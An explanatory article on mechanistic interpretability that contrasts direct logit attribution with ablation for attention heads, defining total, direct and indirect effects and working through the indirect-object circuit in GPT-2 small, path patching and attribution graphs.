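# Direct and indirect effects in assigning roles to attention heads

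## Two ways to score an attention head

A transformer language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Each of its layers contains several attention heads, which read from earlier token positions and write a vector at the current one. GPT-2 small, an early model that is still a standard test subject, has 144 heads. DeepMind's much larger Chinchilla 70B has 5,120, with 64 in each of its 80 layers. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks, and they want to describe what individual heads do. A typical claim is that a head copies a name to the output, or that it supplies the information another head uses to determine where it attends.

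The usual evidence for a head's role comes from one of two measurements. Direct logit attribution (DLA) multiplies the vector that the head writes by the model's output matrix to find how much the head itself adds to the right token's score. Ablation removes the head, runs the rest of the model without it, and records how far that score falls. The two numbers often disagree. Removing some heads that write strongly for the right answer barely lowers the score, while removing others that write almost nothing to the output lowers it a lot. Both numbers can be correct, because they measure different causal quantities, whose relationship follows from the transformer's arithmetic.

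### How heads and MLPs make a prediction

At every token position the model keeps a running sum of vectors, the residual stream. The sum starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model stores for each token in its vocabulary. In each layer, the attention heads read the stream and each adds a vector to it. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a feed-forward sublayer that works on one position at a time, reads the stream and adds its own vector. In some models, such as the Pythia family, the MLP runs in parallel with the heads, but their outputs are still added to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, so whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component writes the opposite.

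To update the stream at one position, a head first computes a value vector from the stream at each position it can attend to. It sums these vectors using attention weights, which it gets by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each of those positions. It then multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one by changing its queries or keys, which alters where the later head attends, or by changing its values, which alters what information it moves. What the earlier head itself writes to the output includes neither effect.

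Attention is usually described as stacking the results of all heads in a layer and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix splits into blocks, one per head, so the layer's output is exactly the sum of separate head outputs. Each head's output is therefore a well-defined vector, but it is easy to write an ablation that fails to isolate it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines code that zeroes a slice of the attention module's output after the matrix has mixed all the heads together. On a copying task, the per-head effects from this code had a correlation of 0.057 with those from ablating before the matrix, and the two methods had none of their five most important heads in common.

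After the last layer the model divides the stream by a normalisation scale and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. Write $c_i$ for the embedding, or for the vector that head or MLP number $i$ adds at the final position, and $\sigma$ for the scale. Then

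$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, W_U \sum_i c_i .$$

Chinchilla uses RMSNorm, where $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the entries of the final stream. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. That subtraction is linear, so analysts can fold it into $W_U$ along with the learned gain and bias, up to a constant, leaving only the division by $\sigma$.

### Direct logit attribution

The formula is nearly a plain sum over components. The obstacle is $\sigma$, which depends on the whole stream and so on every component at once. DLA gets round this by taking $\sigma$ at the value it had in the actual run and treating it as a constant. The logit of token $t$ then splits into one term per component, and the term for a head with output $h$ is

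$$\text{DLA}_t(h) = \frac{w_t \cdot h}{\sigma},$$

where $w_t$ is the row of $W_U$ for that token. The method is cheap. As Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, note, a single forward pass gives the contributions of all components in parallel, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each. In Chinchilla 70B that would be 5,120 runs per prompt for the heads alone.

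The idea grew out of the logit lens, which a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong proposed in 2020. The logit lens takes the running sum after some middle layer, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and reads the result as a provisional prediction. Elhage and colleagues argued that, because this sum is only the components' outputs added together, it makes more sense to ask how each part of it connects to the logits. An induction head looks for an earlier copy of the current token and copies whatever followed it. For such a head, they displayed a "logit effect", which is the head's output multiplied by $W_U$ and read at the entry for the next token. This is DLA without the layer normalisation scale, which they left out to keep the mathematics simple.

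The change of object affects how far one can trust the number. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions from the middle layers of some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A DLA value is an actual term in the sum that produced the model's logit, not an estimate of what a middle layer predicts. However, DLA misses anything the head wrote that later layers must convert before it can affect the output.

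A raw contribution to one logit can still mislead, because softmax ignores any constant added to all logits. A head that raises every token's logit by 1.0 changes no probabilities. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) therefore subtract the mean over the whole vocabulary. Lieberum and colleagues, who study multiple-choice questions, subtract the mean over the letters A, B, C and D. This isolates a component's effect on the choice between letters, but it hides any component that raises all four together. Constants also cancel in the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one. To score this difference, replace $w_t$ in the formula with $w_{\text{correct}} - w_{\text{wrong}}$.

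Lieberum and colleagues report that replacing any one component in Chinchilla 70B changes the final scale $\sigma$ only slightly, because the scale depends mostly on the last few layers. They warn that treating $\sigma$ as constant may be a poor approximation when components in those layers are set to zero. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) also fixes the scale, notes that the contributions then approximately add up to the correct token's logit, and uses DLA alongside ablation.

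### Removing a head

To ablate a head is to replace its output with something else and let the computation carry on from there. The versions differ in what goes into the gap. Zero ablation puts in the zero vector. Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation puts in the output that the same head produced on a different input. (McGrath and colleagues also list noise ablation, which takes the head's output on an input with random noise added.)

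Zero ablation and mean ablation remove different things. Suppose a head adds 1.5 logits to some token on every prompt in a set, and another 0.5 on just one of them. On that prompt, zero ablation removes 2.0 logits, while mean ablation removes only about 0.5 because the average already includes the constant part. The right figure depends on whether the claim is about everything the head contributes or about its response to this input.

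Zero ablation is the simplest to code, but McGrath and colleagues object that it usually puts the network in a state unlike any that occurred in training. They regard resample ablation as probably the most principled choice, since every replacement is an output that the head actually produces. The average used in mean ablation may be a vector that the head never produces. Mean ablation averages the head's outputs and measures the effect once, whereas resample ablation measures the effect of each replacement and then averages the effects. Because later layers are not linear, the two methods can give different results. Resampling also takes more computation, because single replacements give noisy results and so several are needed. McGrath and colleagues drew theirs from 15 alternative prompts.

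Rushing and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They run the model on another text and store the head's output. Then they run the model on the original text, replace the head's output with the stored one, continue the forward pass, and compare the correct token's logit with its value in the intact run. They choose the other text at random from ordinary training data, so the stored output usually has little to do with the original prompt. Lieberum and colleagues instead use another question from the same multiple-choice set, with a different correct letter. This swap preserves whatever the head does on every such question, so the measured effect comes from what depends on the particular question and its answer.

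### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms for comparing DLA with ablation come from causal inference. They suit neural networks unusually well because a network's program is its causal graph. Each component's output is a variable, its causes are the variables the component reads, and an experimenter can set any of them. Lieberum and colleagues illustrate the terms with a three-node graph in which A acts on B both directly and through C. A's total effect on B is the change in B when A changes and everything else responds. The direct effect is the change in B when only the value B receives straight from A changes. The indirect effect is the effect A has on B through C.

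Let $Y$ be the correct token's logit or the logit difference, $h$ the attention head's output in the intact run, and $\tilde h$ the value that replaces it.

- The **total effect** is $Y$ in the intact run minus $Y$ after the swap, with every later component recomputed. Ablation measures this.
- The **direct effect** is $Y$ in the intact run minus $Y$ after the swap, with every later component kept at the value it had in the intact run.
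- The **indirect effect** is the part of the total effect that passes through later components.

With the subtraction in this order, a positive number means that losing the head hurts the correct answer. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a helpful head has a negative effect in their equations. All three quantities also depend on the prompt or set of prompts used to measure them. For example, *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports that zeroing three heads of Gemma-4-26B, a model that takes images as well as text, reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on a reasoning task to chance. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy was still 100% with the same heads zeroed.

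McGrath and colleagues derive the link between DLA and the direct effect. If later components keep their old values, the only term of the sum that changes is the head's own, and with $\sigma$ fixed

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{w \cdot (h - \tilde h)}{\sigma},$$

where $w$ stands for the row of $W_U$, or the difference of rows, that goes with $Y$. This is the head's DLA minus the DLA of its replacement. For zero ablation the replacement contributes nothing and the direct effect equals DLA exactly. For resample ablation the gap is usually negligible, McGrath and colleagues say, provided the replacement does not itself favour the correct token.

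When the metric is the logit difference, the direct effect can be larger than the DLA. For example, a head might add 2.0 to the logit difference in favour of whichever of two names is correct. If the paired prompt swaps the names, the replacement output adds 2.0 in favour of the wrong name, so the direct effect is 4.0 while the DLA is 2.0. Both scores are correct, and they differ because the experiment replaces a push toward the right answer with an equal push away from it.

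One can also measure the direct effect by experiment, without holding the normalisation scale constant. The final residual stream is a sum, so one can subtract the head's old output from it, add the new one, and recompute the normalisation and the logits. This is the simplest case of path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes.

### What later components add or take away

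The additive form of the stream also gives the total effect a simple expression. When a head's output changes, earlier layers and the other heads in its own layer have no way to register it, so their terms are the same in both runs and cancel in the subtraction. The head's own term changes, and so may the term of any component that comes after it. With the scale fixed,

$$\text{total effect} = \underbrace{\frac{w\cdot(h-\tilde h)}{\sigma}}_{\text{direct effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j\ \text{later}} \frac{w\cdot(c_j-\tilde c_j)}{\sigma}}_{\text{indirect effect}},$$

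where $c_j$ is what later component $j$ writes in the intact run and $\tilde c_j$ what it writes after the ablation. Which components count as later depends on the architecture. If the MLP follows the heads, the MLP in the ablated head's own layer belongs to the sum. If it runs beside them, it does not.

Every term in this identity is the direct effect of some component, since a component can change the logits only by writing to the final stream. A head's indirect effect is the sum of the changes in what later components write directly. This sum can be positive if later components relied on the head and write less for the right answer without it. It can be negative if they compensate for the head's removal (self-repair) or if they had been cancelling its output and now have less to cancel (erasure).

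Rushing and Nanda use the same decomposition to measure compensation. They subtract the change in the head's own direct effect from the change in the logit and attribute the remainder to later components. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but the logit drops by only 0.2 when the head is ablated, so later components have restored about 0.3. In the terms above, the direct effect is 0.5, the total effect is 0.2 and the indirect effect is −0.3. In any real ablation, the normalisation scale can also change, which adds another term that can be large enough to matter.

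The indirect effect can also be defined without subtraction. McGrath and colleagues set the later components to their ablation values and restore the head itself, so that only the changes in the later components affect the output. If those values are the ones that result from ablating the head, and the scale stays fixed, this gives the same number as total minus direct, because the order in which one changes the terms of a sum doesn't matter. If the scale can change, the two results can differ.

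*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024), a short derivation, uses "indirect" in yet another sense. Leaving out normalisation, it writes the logits as $W_U(a + R(a))$, where $a$ is the head's output and $R(a)$ is the rest of the computation, and calls $W_U a$ the direct effect and $W_U R(a)$ the indirect effect. The split is algebraically correct, but $W_U R(a)$ includes everything the rest of the model contributes to the logits, and it would be large even if nothing downstream depended on the head. The indirect effect of an ablation that replaces $a$ with $\tilde a$ is the difference $W_U R(a) - W_U R(\tilde a)$, which is zero in that case.

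### Heads at earlier positions

So far we have considered only what a head writes at the final token position, where the model makes its prediction. A head also writes at every earlier position, but that output has no direct effect on the final prediction, because the logits for the next token are computed from the stream at the last position alone. MLPs and the unembedding work within one position, so information from an earlier position can reach the last one only through an attention head in a later layer. McGrath and colleagues note that only units at the same token position as the output can have a direct effect. All other units have only indirect effects, however important they are and whichever ablation or scale is used.

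DLA can miss a head that another head depends on, as it does in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer models. An induction head in these models must find the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one. It can do so only because a first-layer head has written, at each position, information about the previous token. The induction head's keys carry that information, and its query matches against them. Ablating the first-layer head stops the induction head from finding its target, yet DLA counts the first-layer head's contribution from that earlier position to the final logits as zero.

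### A worked example

In a hypothetical model, three heads act at the final position, in the order C, A, B. All figures are contributions to the correct token's logit. Ablating a head sets its output to zero, and the scale is held fixed. In the intact run, C contributes 0.1, A contributes 2.0 and B contributes 1.0. The rest of the model contributes the same amount in every run, so we leave it out.

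| Run | C writes | A writes | B writes | Sum | Fall from the intact run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | – |
| A removed | 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| C removed | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

A's DLA and direct effect are both 2.0. When A is removed, B's contribution rises from 1.0 to 2.5 and restores 1.5 of the missing 2.0, so A's total effect is 0.5 and its indirect effect is −1.5. In the intact model, which produces the predictions, A writes twice as much for the answer as B does, but a researcher with only the ablation result might call A a minor head.

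Head C has a direct effect of only 0.1, so it would be easy to miss in a ranking by DLA. But its output feeds into A's queries and determines where A attends. Without C, A attends elsewhere and A's contribution falls from 2.0 to 0.3. Ablating C therefore removes 0.1 from C itself and 1.7 from A, for a total effect of 1.8. C scores well above A under ablation, even though A's DLA score is twenty times C's.

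The last row assumes that B stays at 1.0 when A weakens, but B might not. If B compensated for three quarters of A's loss, as it did when A was absent, it would restore about 1.3 of the 1.7, and C's total effect would shrink to roughly 0.5 even though C itself worked the same way. A total effect therefore reflects everything downstream of the head, including compensation for other heads that depend on it.

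The two scores also cannot identify the mechanism by themselves. A would get the same 2.0 and 0.5 if B had been writing −1.5, cancelling part of A's output, and wrote nothing once A was gone. That mechanism would be erasure, whereas the table shows self-repair. Distinguishing them requires looking at what the later components write in each run.

### "Indirect effect" with the input changed

The same literature also uses the term in a second way. In causal mediation analysis, a researcher changes a treatment and asks how much of its effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied this to language models in 2020, with the prompt as the treatment and a neuron or an attention head as the mediator. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an example of the kind of change they made, in which replacing "nurse"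 with "man" in "The nurse said that" changes the model's continuation from "she" to "he". The natural indirect effect (NIE) through a head is the part of the prompt's influence that passes through that head.

To estimate it, one runs the original prompt $x$ but gives the head the output it had on the changed prompt $x'$. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call this operation noising. Write $Y(x, h(x'))$ for the outcome on prompt $x$ when the head has its value from $x'$. The estimate is

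$$Y(x, h(x)) - Y(x, h(x')).$$

In resample ablation with a paired prompt, the researcher runs the model on $x$, replaces the head's output with its output from $x'$, lets everything later respond, and subtracts the result from that of the intact run. The difference is the total effect of the head if the head is treated as the thing changed, and the natural indirect effect through the head if the prompt is. (Causal theorists disagree over which of the two prompts should form the background run, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the convention that fits noising.) Zero and mean ablation can be read only as measuring the head's total effect, because their replacement values don't come from a particular changed prompt.

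Published work uses both names, "total effect" and "indirect effect". Lieberum and colleagues swap a component's output between two prompts and report its total effect. *Matching Object or Relation?* does the same with single heads in Gemma-4-26B and calls the method causal mediation. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports a "causal indirect effect" for each head. It works in the opposite direction, inserting the head's average output from intact prompts into a prompt with scrambled examples and recording how much the probability of the expected token rises. Rushing and Nanda describe ablation as capturing a head's full effect and mention that the technique is also called causal mediation analysis.

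"Direct" and "indirect" refer to different paths in the two framings. When the head is changed, the direct effect goes straight from the head to the output, and the indirect effect goes through later components. When the prompt is changed, the indirect effect covers every path from the prompt through the head, whether or not it then passes through later components, and the direct effect covers every path that bypasses the head, including those through other heads. The NIE through a head therefore includes the head's direct effect on the logits.

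The heads in the worked example show how the indirect effect differs from the NIE. Suppose that swapping in outputs from the paired prompt has the same effect as removal did in the table. Then C has an indirect effect of 1.7 and an NIE of 1.8, close enough that someone could confuse the two without noticing. A has an indirect effect of −1.5 and an NIE of 0.5, which have opposite signs.

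## Predicting a name in GPT-2: heads that write the answer and heads that guide them

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out which attention heads produce that prediction. They traced the causes backwards from the logits, so they first found the heads that write the name. They found the heads that determine which name gets written only on the second pass, because those heads influence where the first group attends and add little to the output themselves.

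### The task and the replacement prompts

In the indirect object identification task, each sentence names two people, then repeats one of the names as the subject of a second clause. The correct next word is the other name, the indirect object (IO). Four token positions matter: the IO name, the first and second mentions of the subject (S1 and S2), and the final word "to" (END), where the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in either order.

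They scored the model by the logit of the IO name minus that of the subject. Across 100,000 sentences the mean difference was 3.56, which makes the IO name about 35 times as probable as the subject, and the IO name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The IO name's own probability averaged 49%, so most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names.

To "knock out" a head, they replace its output with its mean over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated random names, like "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". These sentences keep the grammar, but no name occurs twice and nothing singles out one answer. Averaging over ordinary task sentences would have removed too little, because every such sentence contains a repeated name, and the average output of a head that detects repetition would still indicate one. They had tried zero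 ablation first and found the results noisy.

### Path patching to the logits

Ablating a head mixes its direct effect with whatever later heads do in response. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate the two. It needs a sender, which is the head under test, and a receiver, which is the place where its influence should arrive. The procedure takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the three-name sentence and store every head's output.
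2. Run the original sentence and store every head's output.
3. Run the original sentence again. Give the sender its output from the three-name sentence and hold every other head at its stored original output. Let the MLPs and layer normalisations respond to the change, and save what arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original sentence a last time with the saved value inserted at the receiver. Let everything after the receiver respond, and compare the logit difference with that of the intact model.

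On the first pass the receiver was the end of the residual stream, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding came after it. The test was repeated for every head at END, and each result was averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Only a few heads in the last layers mattered much. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer comes first, and both numbers count from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, because these "negative name mover" heads normally lower the logits of the names they attend to.

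A large direct effect shows that a head writes something that favours "Mary" over "John". It leaves open how the head arrives at "Mary". The authors' hypothesis was that 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy whichever name they attend to, and they called them name movers. On average these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the IO token. The more attention they gave a name, the further their output pointed in that name's direction in the unembedding, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. (These projections leave out the final normalisation. The authors tried to approximate it and got similar correlations.)

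The third check depends less on the particular sentence. They took the residual stream at a name token just after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only to that token, and unembedded the result. The copy score is how often the original name is among the top five tokens. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

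Together, these results are good evidence that a name mover copies the name it attends to. It would also copy "John" if it attended to that name, so the choice between the names depends on where the head attends, which still has to be explained.

### The heads that act on the name movers' queries

Wang and colleagues focused on the name movers' queries, which these heads compute at END. They set aside the values because those seemed to carry the name itself. They also ruled out the keys at the IO position, reasoning that the name comes too early in the sentence for its keys to hold much information about the task.

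So they ran path patching again with the name movers' queries as the receiver. The sender's changed output now reaches the logits only by altering where the name movers attend. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention from the IO name towards S1. They named these S-Inhibition heads because, in the intact model, the heads reduce the name movers' attention to the subject.

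Wang and colleagues call this a "direct effect" on the queries. Its effect on the logits is part of each head's *indirect* effect, because it passes through the name movers' attention, so the head's DLA doesn't include it.

The S-Inhibition heads attend mostly to S2, with an average weight of 0.51, and their output turned out to carry two kinds of information. One is the identity of the repeated name (the token signal). The other is where its first mention stands (the position signal). To separate them, the authors built sentences in which one signal was random or reversed, took the S-Inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences, inserted them into the original run and let everything later respond. The logit differences were:

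| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals' effects on the logit difference are very nearly additive. If $p$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed token signal, the logit difference is about $2.31p + 0.99t$, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. When both signals are reversed, the logit difference is almost as large as the baseline but favors "John" instead of "Mary". The name movers still copy a name, but they now attend to S1.

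*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reaches a compatible result with a different search method. It swaps the outputs of sets of heads at the last position between prompts and looks for the smallest set sufficient for the behaviour. The candidates included name movers, backup heads and S-Inhibition heads. In GPT-2 small, the smallest sufficient set was three of the four S-Inhibition heads. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, against a threshold of 0.9. The set contains no name movers, which makes sense if the queries they receive determine what they copy, since changing the signal from upstream would then be enough to change what they copy.

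### Back to the repeated name

The S-Inhibition heads carry the position of S1 but attend to S2 rather than S1, so some earlier head must have written the information at S2. Path patching into the S-Inhibition heads' values revealed four such heads at the S2 position. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, known as duplicate token heads, attend from S2 to S1. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token *after* S1, which is the pattern of an induction head.

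Path patching into the keys of heads 5.5 and 6.9 at the token after S1 identified the previous token heads they rely on, 2.2 and 4.11. Wang and colleagues then tested all these heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the two highest previous-token scores in the model, 5.5 and 6.9 ranked in the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 ranked in the top three for attending to duplicates.

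The induction heads have an unusual role in this circuit because their output serves as a pointer to S1, not a prediction of the next token. Replacing the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with a different position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads did. Using outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. Wang and colleagues did not check the weights for how the duplicate token heads detect a match or how the induction heads produce a pointer.

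All these heads act at positions before END, so their DLA for the prediction is zero. Ranking heads by DLA would therefore identify the name movers but not the heads that influence which name they copy.

If the model relies on repetition to rule out the subject, then repeating the IO name too should make it more likely to predict the subject by mistake. "Interpretability in the Wild" tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the subject's logit was higher than the IO name's 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence mentioned the subject instead, the difference was 3.64 and the subject's logit was higher only 0.4% of the time. These results fit the account, though the paper concedes that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

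*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, then examined a second task, in which the prompt lists coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads, including the main mover heads, but different heads guided the movers. On the colour task, the guiding heads attended to the object named in the question, and blocking their attention to the question cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, roughly what guessing among the three colours would give. The inhibition heads were active, but patching them slightly improved the logit difference, by 1–3%. Accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers adjusted four middle-layer heads so that the circuit worked more as it does with names. The role of a mover head seems to carry over between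 these tasks better than that of an inhibition head.

### Testing many routes at once

Path patching in its original form tests one link at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* extends it to any set of routes from input to output. The experimenter hypothesizes which routes matter, then feeds the original text along those routes and a different text along all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change. Two routes can share a component and need different inputs, so the method first rewrites the network as a tree, with a separate copy of each component for every route that uses it.

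One test of this method examined induction in a two-layer model without MLPs. Each hypothesis was scored from 0%, as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads do not matter, to 100%, the same loss as the original model on every token. The textbook explanation, in which a single previous token head supplies the induction head's keys, scored 28.2%, leaving most of the behaviour unexplained even though each step it describes was real. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to the token itself raised the score to 48.6%, and allowing matches on several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. The final version also included one induction head's tendency to copy earlier tokens that are likely to recur, whether or not the preceding token matches, and scored 73.5%.

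A high score would not show that the list is complete either. In the paper's example, identical components decide the output by majority vote. Any majority of them can reproduce the result, so a list that omits the others would still score high. A similar problem arose with GPT-2 small on the name task.

### Knocking out the name movers

The three name movers had the largest positive direct effects of any heads in the model. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three together to check whether they had missed any similar heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18.

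"Interpretability in the Wild" then repeated path patching to the logits with the name movers still knocked out. Heads that had contributed slightly before were now the main contributors. The paper calls the eight strongest that did not already belong to another class backup name movers: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. Four of these behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. The remaining two favour the subject, one at S1 and the other at S2. The negative name movers also pushed less against the answer, and 10.7 began to favour it.

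The first pass had given no hint of this because it holds all other heads fixed. That is what makes it suitable for measuring what a name mover contributes in the intact model, and unsuitable for predicting what happens when the name mover is gone. (A single-head test can also miss the backups themselves. In a 2026 reanalysis of this circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the natural indirect effect ranks them too low.)

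Two of the eight "backup" heads cannot respond to the loss, although the name suggests that all of them do. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a change to 9.6 and 9.9 can't reach 9.0 and 9.7, because all four are in the same layer. Knocking out 10.0 can't affect 9.0 and 9.7 either, because it is in a later layer. These two heads therefore write exactly the same vectors before and after the knockout, and their measured direct effects can change only through the later MLPs and the final normalisation. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not to that of 10.0. Only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to the loss of all three.

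Wang and colleagues also ran the 26-head circuit with all other heads knocked out. In the main text, the circuit's logit difference is about 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's, but the appendix table of further knockouts starts from 2.62. In that table, removing the three name movers lowers it to 2.11, while removing the four S-Inhibition heads lowers it to 0.24. Removing the S-Inhibition heads has a much larger effect, even though they write nothing resembling a name, because the name movers and most of their backups depend on the signal these heads provide about which name to avoid.

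A single ablation can badly misrepresent a head's role. Head 9.6 has one of the largest positive direct effects in the model, but the table shows that ablating it when 9.9 and 10.0 are already ablated raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. That result alone would suggest that 9.6 harms the task. Later heads presumably compensate for more than 9.6 had contributed.

The paper does not establish why GPT-2 has these backups. It suggests that the cause may be dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so encourages it to work when parts are missing, but it does not test the idea. The circuit was also incomplete. A greedy search found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model left the two differing by as much as 3.09.

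### What "direct" leaves free to respond

The direct effect that Wang and colleagues measured is wider than the one defined earlier, which holds every later component fixed. In the third run of path patching the other heads are frozen and the MLPs are not. A head's output can therefore pass through one or more MLPs on its way to the logits and still count as direct. With the normalisation scale fixed for simplicity, the quantity is

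$$\frac{w\cdot(h-\tilde h)}{\sigma} \;+\; \sum_{m\ \text{later MLPs}} \frac{w\cdot(m-\hat m)}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ is what a later MLP writes in the intact run and $\hat m$ is what it writes when the sender has changed and all other heads have not. The first term is the direct effect as defined earlier. DLA has nothing that corresponds to the second.

Suppose a head directly adds 0.3 to the logit difference, and a later MLP adds another 0.8 in response to the head's output. If the replacement output favors neither name, DLA gives 0.3 and path patching gives 1.1. If the MLP had instead added −0.3, DLA would still give 0.3, but path patching would give zero.

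The room for disagreement depends on the head's layer. In GPT-2 small the MLP comes after the heads in each layer, so two MLPs follow head 10.0 at END and all twelve follow a head in layer 0. An early head with a large "direct" effect in this sense may write something that doesn't resemble the answer until an MLP transforms it.

Wang and colleagues wanted a circuit made of heads, since only heads move information between positions, so they treated the MLPs as part of the path from one head to the next. Merullo and colleagues did the same. The MLPs still affect the output, however. Knocking out any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but knocking out all of these later MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

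Path patching to the logits therefore shows that a head's output produces the name without the help of another head, but it cannot, by itself, establish that the head *writes* the name. For the name movers, the copy scores supply the missing evidence, because they are computed from each head's own matrices with no later MLP involved.

### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

Freezing different quantities gives "direct" a third meaning. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents attribution graphs for models built by Anthropic. The method replaces the MLPs with a trained substitute made up of features, which are units that tend to respond to recognisable concepts. The graph shows how strongly each active feature in a prompt contributes to later features and to the logits. To make these contributions linear, the method freezes the normalisation scales and the attention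 patterns at their values in the actual run.

Under this scheme, a later head still moves changed content between positions, but it can't change where it attends. An edge from a feature to the logits covers every route that runs through the residual stream and the heads' value and output matrices without passing through a later MLP. Wang and colleagues' arrangement is almost the reverse, since the MLPs respond and the other heads do not.

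| Measure | Object changed or scored | What can respond on the way to the logits |
|---|---|---|
| DLA | a head | nothing |
| Path patching to the logits, Wang and colleagues | a head | later MLPs and the normalisation |
| Direct edge to the logits, Ameisen and colleagues | a feature | what later heads carry, with attention patterns fixed |
| Ablation | a head | everything later |

An attribution graph built this way for the Mary and John sentence could show "Mary" features contributing to the "Mary" logit through the name movers, but not why the name movers attend to "Mary". The S-Inhibition heads act by changing the name movers' queries, which affect only the attention pattern, and the graph holds that pattern constant. The graph would therefore miss the part of Wang and colleagues' finding about how the S-Inhibition heads guide the name movers.

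Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and write that in many cases it makes the graphs "essentially useless". In their simplest example, a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku follows with "Sally". The graph attributes this output to the earlier "Sally" token but omits why the model attended to that token, which is that "Aunt" came before it.

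### Explaining where a head attends

Four months later Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied the missing part. Before the softmax, a head's attention score for a pair of positions is a product of the two residual streams, $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $q$ is the position that attends, $k$ the position attended to, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If each stream is a sum of features, with strengths $a_i$ and directions $f_i$ on the query side and $b_j$ and $g_j$ on the key side, then apart from bias and error terms the score is

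$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j .$$

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. The method also computes how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so an analyst can find the heads that contribute to an edge and see which features made them attend where they did.

For the "Sally" prompt, the relevant heads combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature on the "Sally" token, only where these heads compute their keys, made the model stop predicting "Sally" and produce generic aunt names instead. The feature had to be removed in roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when the attention patterns of the remaining heads were frozen. The paper tentatively attributes this difference to later heads starting to attend to "Sally" when the first ones stop.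 If so, this is the same general kind of compensation as in GPT-2 small.

The restoration is incomplete, and this matters for S-Inhibition heads. A position can gain attention weight because its own score rises or because another position's score falls, but the formula explains one score at a time. A signal that steers attention to "Mary" by lowering the score of "John" appears as a negative term at the "John" position, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out such terms.

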